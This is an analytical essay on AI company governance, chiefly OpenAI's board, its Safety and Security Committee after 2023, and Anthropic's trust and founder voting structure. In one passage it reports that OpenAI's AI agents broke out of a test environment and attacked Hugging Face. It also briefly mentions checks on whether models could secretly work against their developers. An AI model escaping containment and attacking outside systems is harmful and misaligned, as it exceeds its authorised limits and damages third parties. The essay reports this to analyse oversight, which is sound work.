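| A release halted over the chief executive's objection, at some point in three years | 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% |
| No such halt in three years | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 45% |
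| No public news of a halt in three years, when only one halt in four becomes public | 95% | 99.5% | 0.95 | 49% |

The quiet year does not change her odds, and ten quiet years would not either. The halted release multiplies her odds by 0.20 / 0.02 = 10, from even to 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10 / 11, or about 91 per cent.

Even when deterrence is strong, a halt is unlikely, because a chief executive who fears the directors usually withdraws a proposal before they can refuse it. But a halt would show that the directors are willing to act and that he obeys when they do, which is much of what he would need to believe to be careful next time.

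The 91 per cent depends heavily on the smallest number in the table, the chance that a weak board would halt a release. If that chance were 10 per cent, perhaps because some models are so obviously dangerous that anyone would stop them, the ratio would fall to 2 and the result to 67 per cent. Halting a model after a public disaster would therefore be much weaker evidence of a strong board than halting a model most people thought was fine.

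Secrecy barely weakens the evidence from a halt that becomes known, provided that halts are equally likely to leak under both hypotheses. But it makes silence almost useless as evidence, because an observer cannot tell a committee that never acted from one that acted privately.

She also has to avoid counting one dispute twice. Suppose a director's resignation has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a newspaper story about a dispute over candour has a ratio of 2. If the two are independent, they raise her odds from even to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. If the resigning director was the newspaper's source, both came from the same dispute, and her odds should be closer to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

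### Evidence from inside the boardroom

Researchers have occasionally seen what happens in board meetings. In *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2011), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach used the minutes of board and committee meetings at companies in which the Israeli government had a large stake. The state authority that supervises those companies allowed them access. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report eleven companies, but the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2012 summary of the same title counts nine, with a year of minutes from each.

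Supervising managers accounted for 67 per cent of the issues the boards discussed. Managers presented a single option on 99 per cent of issues, and the boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3 per cent. Counting only disagreements would understate how active these directors were, because they also asked for more information on 8 per cent of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1 per cent. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that the board did at least one of these things or voted differently from the chief executive in 63 per cent of meetings.

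The 3.3 per cent figure supports the warning about quiet years. If a committee considered six major releases a year, and each had a 3.3 per cent chance of a disagreement, it would have no disagreements in 82 per cent of years. Researchers can't use the figure to measure how much the managers feared their directors, because managers who bring one option may have chosen it for its chances of approval. To study deterrence, they would also need earlier drafts that show what managers took out before the meeting.

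There is more evidence from China because listed companies there must disclose directors' dissent. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, studied individual votes from 2004 to 2012. They compared directors on the same board, so differences between companies or between the proposals managers put forward could not explain the results. Directors with more at stake in their careers, judged by age and reputation, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later got more seats on other boards and were less likely to be penalized by regulators.

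Jiang and colleagues also found that dissent improved governance mainly through shareholders, creditors and regulators, who learned from it and responded. If a committee keeps its objections secret, these outsiders cannot respond to them. The chief executive then has only the directors to fear, and they may be reluctant to act alone.

Dissent can also rise for reasons that have little to do with a board's strength. The journal version of Khanna and Ma's 2013 paper, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, links dissent by independent directors in China to a breakdown in the exchange of favours between directors. Directors were more likely to object after the chair who appointed them had left, or in the sixty days before a departure such as the chair's. A burst of objections at an AI company could therefore mean that its leader was already on the way out. An objection from a director whom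 the chief executive helped to choose, made while the chief executive's job was secure, would be more surprising and so better evidence of a strong board.

Directors may express doubts even when they vote in favour. *Consentient Votes With Reservation* (2026) examines the reports that independent directors in China must publish on certain transactions, and how investors react to the tone of those reports when the directors vote yes. If an AI company's safety committee published similar opinions on major releases, outsiders could see its doubts without waiting for it to halt a release.

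### Comparing conduct over time and across companies

One design compares OpenAI before and after November 2023. Altman and Brockman are in both periods, so differences in character between leaders can't explain a change. But Musk's lawsuit revealed memos, messages and sworn testimony about the years before the dismissal, while most of what outsiders know about the later years comes from announcements and the press, so the later board would probably look better informed even if nothing had changed.

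Comparing companies can remove trends that affect the whole industry. Suppose OpenAI's directors heard of 60 per cent of launches before the public did in the early period and 80 per cent in the later one, while the figures at another developer were 70 and 85 per cent. OpenAI's figure rose by 20 points and the other company's by 15, so the estimated effect of the reversal on OpenAI is five points. But the other company's leaders also saw the reversal, and if it changed their conduct, the estimate will be wrong.

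A company whose leader controls the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, makes a better comparison. Meta's board could not have kept him out before November 2023 and cannot now, so he had little to learn from the reversal about his own job. If he became more open with his directors over the same years, the cause was probably something else, such as regulation. Only a few companies are like this, though, so one unusual case could decide the result.

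A change in a board's powers on a known date allows a closer test, provided nobody chose the date in response to the leaders' recent conduct. Lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust wrote in October 2023 that its trustees were to gain the power to elect a majority of directors over time (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). That plan predates the reversal, so a researcher could compare how Anthropic's leaders treated the board shortly before and after each increase in the trustees' power. Leaders who knew the plan might have adjusted early, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

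The changes at OpenAI with known dates are harder to use as tests of deterrence. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the Safety and Security Committee's oversight a key part of their agreements with the company. But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said the agreements largely confirmed authority it already had (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's centre for testing AI models. His arrival might make leaders more careful, but it came soon after serious safety incidents that would have had the same effect.

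### Regulation, lawsuits, incidents and listings

Pressure from regulators can make executives act as if they feared the board. A chief executive may brief the committee punctually because the attorneys general could act if OpenAI broke its agreements. Governments also influence releases directly. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger one release over security concerns. In August 2026 a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of its plans to delay the model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

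Lawsuits change both how leaders behave and what evidence they leave. The parents of a California teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in 2025, which gave its leaders a reason for caution unrelated to the board. Executives who expect to hand over their messages in court may also write fewer of them. A lawsuit can therefore reveal more old disputes while reducing the evidence of new ones.

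Incidents make any company more cautious for a while. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Such a large precaution would normally be good evidence of restraint, but after a breach like this a company might take it whatever its board was like. Technical progress also makes companies more cautious. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that Astra needed stronger safeguards because it had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. More capable models will cause more delays even if leaders' attitude to the directors stays the same.

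A stock listing discloses years of private arrangements at once, so an outsider may mistake new disclosure for new behaviour. It also gives leaders investors to worry about. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' terms once most of its founders have gone, a defence that companies once commonly used against hostile takeovers. A founder preparing for a listing might want such protections even if he expected no trouble from his own directors.

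The best way around these problems is to look for conduct that matters to directors and to hardly anyone else. Regulators, plaintiffs and investors all care whether a model is safe, but few of them care whether directors received the board papers ten days before a meeting or the evening before. If the papers started arriving earlier after directors gained power, while the company's public safety measures stayed the same, fear of the board would be a more convincing explanation.

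### Records that would help, and who could compel them

| Record | What it could reveal | Who could compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Board minutes and papers | When directors learned of a launch or incident, and what they asked | Shareholders of a Delaware company with a proper purpose; courts; attorneys general, for a charity |
| Safety and Security Committee decisions | Halts and conditions, and whether management objected | The attorneys general of California and Delaware; courts |
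| Prospectuses and later filings | Voting rights, powers to appoint directors, resignations over disagreements | The US Securities and Exchange Commission, once a company sells shares to the public |
| Sworn testimony and internal messages | Plans that leaders dropped, and what they expected the directors to do | Courts, and legislative committees with subpoena powers |
| Attorney-general reports | Whether OpenAI kept the promises in its agreements | The attorneys general can publish them; state legislatures could require it |

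Minutes are the most useful of these for establishing when directors learned something, but the company writes them, often with lawyers, and may leave out the argument that led to a decision. The papers sent to directors are harder to revise afterwards. At OpenAI, Kolter can attend all the commercial board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions, so researchers could compare the dates he received documents with launch dates.

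Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes formal authority in detail, but that is only part of what outsiders need to know. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said of companies generally that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because they have to publish so little.

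The committee's decisions would be the most direct evidence in the halted-release example. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee can ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company has dealt with certain risks, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. The attorneys general could ask each year how many releases the committee delayed or approved with conditions, and in how many of those cases management objected. Publishing these numbers would not require OpenAI to reveal a model's weaknesses.

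Without such records, outsiders depend on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, at least two of whom worked on safety. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Bell, *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'*). The researchers wrote in an open letter that they believed the real reason was their safety advocacy (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues have reason to share less, and outsiders could easily mistake a fall in leaks for a fall in disputes.

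## What does OpenAI's record since 2023 show?

Since Altman's return, OpenAI's directors are known to have slowed the company down only by asking it to delay models. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays and that management did not resist. OpenAI's other restraint since 2023 mostly followed a security breach, pressure from attorneys general or public criticism, so much of it might have happened even if nobody had feared the board. The last column of the table gives an assessment of what each event suggests about deterrence.

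| Event | Who decided | Known part of the board | Other likely causes | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024: the review ends and Altman regains his seat | The new board | Chose the lawyers, endorsed his return | The terms of his return | Weaker |
| May 2024: exit agreements and safety departures | Management | None known | Press reports, staff anger | Slightly weaker |
| May to September 2024: a safety committee, which Altman then leaves | The board | Created it | Loss of safety staff | Slightly stronger |
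| December 2024 to May 2025: a plan to end nonprofit control, then its withdrawal | The board | Proposed it and withdrew it | Investors' terms, then attorneys general | Weaker |
| October 2025: the restructuring | OpenAI and two attorneys general | Accepted the conditions | Attorneys general | Stronger over releases, little changed over dismissal |
| By May 2026: two formal delays | The safety committee | Requested them | None known | Stronger |
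| August 2026: pauses in training | OpenAI, which has not named the person or body | Oversight of the breach investigation | The breach, the company's own rules | Little evidence either way |
| September 2026: Paul Christiano's appointment | The Foundation | Appointed him | The breach, an attorney-general deadline | Slightly stronger |
| September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra held back | OpenAI, which has not named the person or body | None known | Researchers' concerns, earlier incidents | Little evidence either way |
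| October and November 2026: three dismissals, then outside assessors | Management | None known | A dispute over leaks, public pledges | Mixed |

### The 2024 review

Altman had accepted an investigation as a condition of his return. Taylor and Summers, two of the three directors then in office, oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, according to a December 2023 update to Altman and Taylor's messages. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

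In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's findings, including that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary does not cover whether dismissing him was wise. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. This supports the directors' claim that they acted because of concerns about his candour, but it does not mean WilmerHale agreed that Altman had been dishonest.

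WilmerHale criticised the old directors for dismissing Altman hastily, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting him answer their concerns. A future board that avoided these faults would be more likely to make a dismissal last, but it would also give the chief executive weeks to organise against it.

The board endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, gave Altman back his seat and added three directors from outside the company, bringing the total to seven. If a majority could still remove a director, Altman's opponents now needed four of the other six, whereas in 2023 they had needed every director except him and Brockman. A majority against him had become easier to assemble, but he was again a member of the board that would vote.

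OpenAI released no written report beyond the summary. The New Yorker, in passages that thezvi quotes, reported that this shocked many current and former employees. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". If that person is right, some directors were overseeing Altman without knowing what the investigators had found, and would struggle to recognise the same conduct if it happened again. But some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review could lead to another investigation. Although they spoke anonymously, their remarks suggest that a is above zero.

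The board also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. In 2023 a director had learned of an unreviewed release in India only because an employee stopped her as she left a meeting. A hotline could let directors learn of such releases without relying on chance, but only if its reports reach them, which OpenAI did not promise in its announcement.

### Exit agreements and safety departures

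In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel the equity of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision, but critics accused him of lying. OpenAI dropped the provision. Nobody has reported that the directors had a part in this. The agreements also bear on d, the chance that directors learn of a breach, because former employees are among the people most likely to reveal one.

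Sutskever and Jan Leike left the same month. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 per cent. When Leike complained to Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing and said the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI denies that it kept better hardware for profitable work. It dissolved the team that year.

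The shortfall is little evidence of what the reversal changed, even though a chief executive who feared a safety-minded board would hesitate to miss a public safety promise by that much. OpenAI made the promise before the dismissal and broke it over a period that probably covers both boards.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The board created the Safety and Security Committee later that May, with Altman as a member. In September 2024 the directors gave the committee its current authority over how OpenAI develops and releases models, and Altman stepped down from it. O'Brien says observers saw his departure as giving the committee more independence. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Its members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, and D'Angelo, the only remaining director who had voted to dismiss Altman.

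The directors acted by unanimous written consent, and Altman was a director, so he must have agreed to the committee. He may have thought it harmless or wanted to repair OpenAI's reputation after the departures. The committee could still constrain him, because people often accept a limit when it barely affects them and remain bound by it when it stops them from doing something they want.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

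In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI. Under the terms, as The Conversation described them in February 2026, the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, with shares and no cap on profits. That December the board proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would own a large stake and do charitable work but no longer control the business. The change would probably have given investors more influence over who sat on the board, and in 2023 OpenAI's investors had wanted Altman back.

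On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Taylor, the chair, said the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. California's attorney general is responsible for protecting charitable assets in the state, so the company could not easily ignore his objections.

The directors withdrew the plan, but they had also proposed it, and no director is known to have opposed it publicly. The main restraint came from officials whom Altman could not replace. The proposal is stronger evidence against deterrence than the withdrawal is for it, because the directors had been willing to give up the control that future boards would need to dismiss a chief executive against investors' wishes. The plan isn't good evidence that Altman feared dismissal, since the investors' terms are enough to explain it.

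### What the 2025 memorandum changed

The California Attorney General's signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions of the October 2025 restructuring. The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the commercial company's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as sole. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, described the removal power as non-exclusive. Others may therefore be able to remove a director, but only the Foundation could fill the empty seat.

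The OpenAI Foundation's power over directors comes from a special class of shares. With narrow exceptions, the company cannot let any other shares vote on directors without the Foundation's written approval. The Conversation therefore confused ownership with votes when it argued that the Foundation, by keeping only 26 per cent of the shares, had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

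The memorandum has no clause on dismissing the chief executive. The directors of a Delaware company choose its officers, so a Foundation board that wanted Altman out would act through the commercial board, if necessary after replacing directors who disagreed. The Foundation board therefore has clear formal authority, but the old board had that too. The old board was defeated because staff were ready to leave and a partner was ready to hire them, and the memorandum does not address either problem.

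It does far more about releases:

- On safety and security matters, the commercial directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation and has, by contract, an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.
- It can require changes up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
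- Its chair may not sit on the commercial board but can attend all of its meetings and see what it receives about safety.

According to Kolter, the committee already had most of these powers, but the directors could have taken them away on their own. Now the Foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes about the agreement. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes.

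A power to halt releases may deter leaders more than a power to dismiss them, even though a halt hurts them much less. Employees who would resign over the loss of their chief executive are unlikely to resign over a three-week delay, so a halt should usually last. Suppose a leader is tempted to present a model for release with a serious risk unresolved, and gains 2 by doing so. He thinks the committee would discover the problem 80 per cent of the time, object half of the time when it did, and prevail in 90 per cent of its objections. A delay would cost him 6, and an objection that he overcame would cost him 1. His expected cost is

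0.8 × 0.5 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1) = 2.2,

which is just enough to deter him. With the earlier illustrative figures, a threat of dismissal that he expected to fail nine times in ten cost him only 0.95. The numbers are invented, but the comparison holds whenever directors are much readier to use the smaller power. It protects only against risks that come before the committee, however, and a model can do harm while the company is still training or testing it.

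### The same people on both boards

Altman, or someone he designates, first decides whether a model is safe to release. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Until Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, Kolter was its only director who did not also sit on the commercial board. Two directors who joined both boards that July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI names as customers on its website.

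Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But with so many directors on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Directors who serve on both must take yearly training in their duties from the commercial company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. Aprill also worries that companies publish too little for outsiders to know how well they are governed. That concern applies especially to the committee, because its proceedings are confidential.

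When asked about staff for safety research at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the commercial company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The campaigners took this as a sign that the directors don't think of the Foundation as an overseer, but it was a reasonable answer to a question about staffing.

The Conversation reported that the nonprofit's 2024 tax filing dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. A director who cites the mission against a risky release therefore has less text to rely on, though the memorandum's separate safety clauses partly make up for this.

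### Two delays

Kolter had earlier declined to say whether the committee had ever held back a model, but he answered under oath at the same trial in May 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims, so the trial did not change OpenAI's structure, but it produced the best evidence yet about the new board. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's questions or requests for more data before a final review had caused a delay, and that there had been no pushback.

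On this account, the committee constrained OpenAI's leaders at least twice, since the models would otherwise have come out sooner. The requests for data also suggest that managers did not always give the committee what it needed, perhaps because they were careless or did not expect close questions. The directors noticed these gaps, which the old board often could not do.

The testimony is weaker evidence than a halt over Altman's objection would be. Managers may have given way because they knew the committee would win, or because the delays were short and they partly agreed. If a board with strong deterrence would produce two such delays 60 per cent of the time and one with weak deterrence 30 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 2, which would raise the probability of strong deterrence from 50 to 67 per cent. The 60 and 30 per cent figures are also guesses. Kolter had some reason to make his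 committee look effective, but he was under oath and gave a specific number that other people at OpenAI could contradict.

Kolter also described only what the committee did, and not whether managers had held anything back because they expected it to object.

### The breach and the August pauses

Two months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence, largely from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations. A week passed before the company realised its own models were behind the attack.

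Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The engineers who judged them unimportant were probably not thinking about the board at all. The chief executive's fear of dismissal can affect such decisions only if it leads him to make staff report near misses upward. And directors cannot learn in time about something the company has failed to notice. The power to halt a release did not help here, because the harm came before any release.

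On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the breach. On 18 August the company announced that it was slowing its training while it adopted new safeguards and updated its Preparedness Framework. It had already paused some training and evaluation of Astra as the model approached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

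The breach and the approaching critical threshold are enough to explain the pauses. The framework already called for development to stop at that threshold, so managers could have paused by following their own rule. The attorneys general added pressure, and their letter came two weeks before the announcement, but the timing alone cannot show that it caused anything. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation of the breach, but not that it had asked for the pauses. Training resumed before the new framework was finished. A demanding committee might have insisted on the new rules first, although it could also have approved interim safeguards in private.

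The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, then in the same month as the breach the committee lost some of the people best placed to warn it about such risks.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

The Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a user-posted article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says that he helped develop a standard method of training language models while at OpenAI and left in 2021 to found a research centre that studies whether models could threaten their makers. It also says that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI did not answer questions about his position.

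Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and stressed that these were rough personal beliefs. A director who believes this has a strong reason to stop a release even if it costs the company billions. Appointing such a director fits fairly well with Schelling's advice to hand a decision to the people with the most resolve.

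Christiano still has only one vote, and he did not join as an opponent of management. He wrote that his fellow committee members, the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking the issues seriously. He is a non-voting observer on the commercial board, so he seems to be the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. The memorandum required a second such director by late October 2026. The attorneys general therefore probably deserve some credit for the kind of seat he holds, and the summer's incidents may explain why he was chosen. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which the committee's secrecy makes difficult.

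### The shelved release

Later that month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company did not say whether management or the committee had made that judgment. OpenAI cited its own researchers' concerns, which suggests that the doubts began inside the company. Under the framework, Altman or his designate would have ruled on them first.

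Altman also had his own reasons to wait. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Releasing a model soon afterwards that his own staff thought unsafe would have been embarrassing. Employees were also pressing for restraint. 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and Altman has responded to his staff before. The federal government had shown an interest in the timing of earlier OpenAI releases, but there is no public evidence that it asked OpenAI to stop this one.

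The decision is only weak evidence about the board, because it had so many other possible causes. If a company whose leaders feared the board would have held the model back 90 per cent of the time, and one with a weak board 80 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. That would raise a 50 per cent probability that the leaders feared the board to only about 53 per cent.

### Autumn 2026

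In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, sent an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked the committee's members to defend open discussion and work with outside safety organisations. Balesni had been working on commitments between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable and, according to the letter, had discussed this work with board members and senior executives. If the dismissals lead other employees to avoid such contact, directors will hear less from staff.

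On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders replied that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The letter had gone to directors, but managers gave the public answer. The committee may have looked into the matter privately. An independent check by the directors would have been a good sign for deterrence, because it would have meant that they did not rely on management's account of a complaint about management.

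A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models, to work inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.

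Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements with the assessors fall short of this, and notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under a White House accord. Anthropic's pledge and the accord therefore explain the agreements better than any known demand from the board does. The assessors may still strengthen the board, since directors will be able to compare what managers tell them with what the assessors publish.

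## What have other AI developers done about the power to remove their leaders?

Since November 2023, founders at several AI developers have made themselves harder to remove. Anthropic gave its seven founders a controlling vote just before it listed its shares in November 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for the first weekend of the crisis, reportedly kept the deciding vote on the board of the company she later founded. These founders may have learned from Altman's dismissal that boards do act, but the terms alone are weak evidence of what anyone learned from its reversal, because technology founders were securing similar terms long before OpenAI existed.

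### Anthropic before the reversal

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The founders set up Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that being a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone for doing so.

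The Trust predates the reversal, and its trustees were to gain power over the board in stages. In May 2024 the trustees chose one of Anthropic's five directors, and TIME reported that they would choose a second that July and a third that November, because the company had passed the necessary fundraising milestones. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, including Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

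The OpenAI crisis made Anthropic's investors and clients nervous. Over Thanksgiving 2023 they kept asking Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them all that it could not. Amodei told TIME that watching OpenAI made him feel Anthropic's structure "was the right approach", and that its checks and balances made such an event much less likely. Both men used the OpenAI case to defend a design they had already chosen.

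Neither of them made clear which part of the crisis Anthropic had ruled out. If they meant that a dismissal would not be reversed within a week, they were claiming that the chance a removal lasts, s, is high. If they meant that Anthropic's directors would not suddenly dismiss the chief executive, they were claiming that the chance directors try, a, is low. Nervous investors probably wanted to hear the second claim, which would reassure them that the company was stable but not that its leaders had much to fear from the board.

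### Who could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive?

The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can elect and remove the "Class T" directors. They hold four of the board's seven seats and could dismiss him if all four agreed.

The trustees do not fully control all four seats, however. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, they elect three directors outright but need the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove the fourth. Anthropic put Daniela Amodei, its president, a co-founder and Dario's sister, on that committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It could do so because the Trust elects a majority of the board, which exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's usual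 requirement that independent directors fill the committee.

Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders control that vote. Just before the listing, Anthropic issued one "Class F" share to a company the founders own together. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Lichtenberg notes that the public's shares can never carry more than 49.9 per cent, however many Anthropic issues.

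If the Trust's three directors want to dismiss Amodei and the founders' three do not, the remaining director decides. The founders can block a candidate for that seat who seems likely to vote against them, which lowers a. But once the director is in office, the trustees and founders can remove him only if both agree, so he has less reason to fear for his seat than OpenAI's old directors had.

The model of the leader's choice gives a rough idea of what this is worth. Suppose that the three directors whom the Trust fully controls would try to remove a leader over one breach in ten that they discover, and that the remaining director would join them half the time. Then a is 0.05 instead of the baseline 0.1. With the other baseline values unchanged, the expected cost of a breach is

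0.5 × 0.05 × 82 = 2.05,

which is barely more than the gain of 2. If the remaining director would join them only one time in three, the cost falls to about 1.4, and the threat no longer deters.

Amodei would also be in a stronger position after being dismissed than Altman was. OpenAI's directors could remove Altman from the board as well as from his job. In a Delaware company, shareholders normally decide whether a director keeps his seat. If Amodei holds one of the three seats that shareholders fill, he could lose his job and stay on the board as long as the founders supported him.

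His fellow founders are a check on him too. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can direct the Class F vote, so four of the other six could vote him off the board without his agreement. If no majority agrees, that vote generally follows the split in the public's votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Close colleagues know more about a leader's conduct than trustees do, and at OpenAI a co-founder cast the deciding vote against Altman. But Anthropic's seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) describes them as close-knit, so a split among them seems less likely than one between them and the trustees.

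Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told The Irish Times (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026) that the changes before the listing had "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally changing the company's governance. That seems right about formal authority, since four of the seven directors still come through the Trust. But dismissing a chief executive takes four votes, so even a veto over one seat matters more than it would in an ordinary decision on which the directors mostly agree.

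### Changing the Trust, or overruling it

Anthropic's shareholders have always had some power over the Trust. Its founding terms allowed a large enough supermajority to change or abolish it without the trustees' consent, and critics complained that the company had not published the details. The 2026 prospectus set out a more elaborate arrangement, and changing the structure now requires several groups to agree. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas described the whole structure to Stokel-Walker as a gamble on the character of the trustees.

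One of those groups is the staff. Anthropic created "Class E" shares for employees other than the founders, which carry votes on certain limited matters but no claim on profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He adds that an employee's share of the Class E votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

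If that reading is correct, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff improvised in November 2023. Employees who objected to a dismissal could vote with the founders to change the body responsible for it, without having to threaten to resign. This procedure is slower and more orderly than an open letter. It also lowers s, because everyone would know in advance that there was a legal way to undo what the trustees had done. A dismissal would be more likely to last if the employees or some of the founders thought it justified.

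The founders' special vote starts to lapse once fewer than three of the seven have been in their joint company for 90 days straight. Libnanews reports that Anthropic takes the founders' share back, without paying for it, after another 450 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date. thezvi expects the founders to run Anthropic until their vote lapses and the Trust to run it afterwards, so the trustees would gain most of their influence after the people they were meant to restrain had left.

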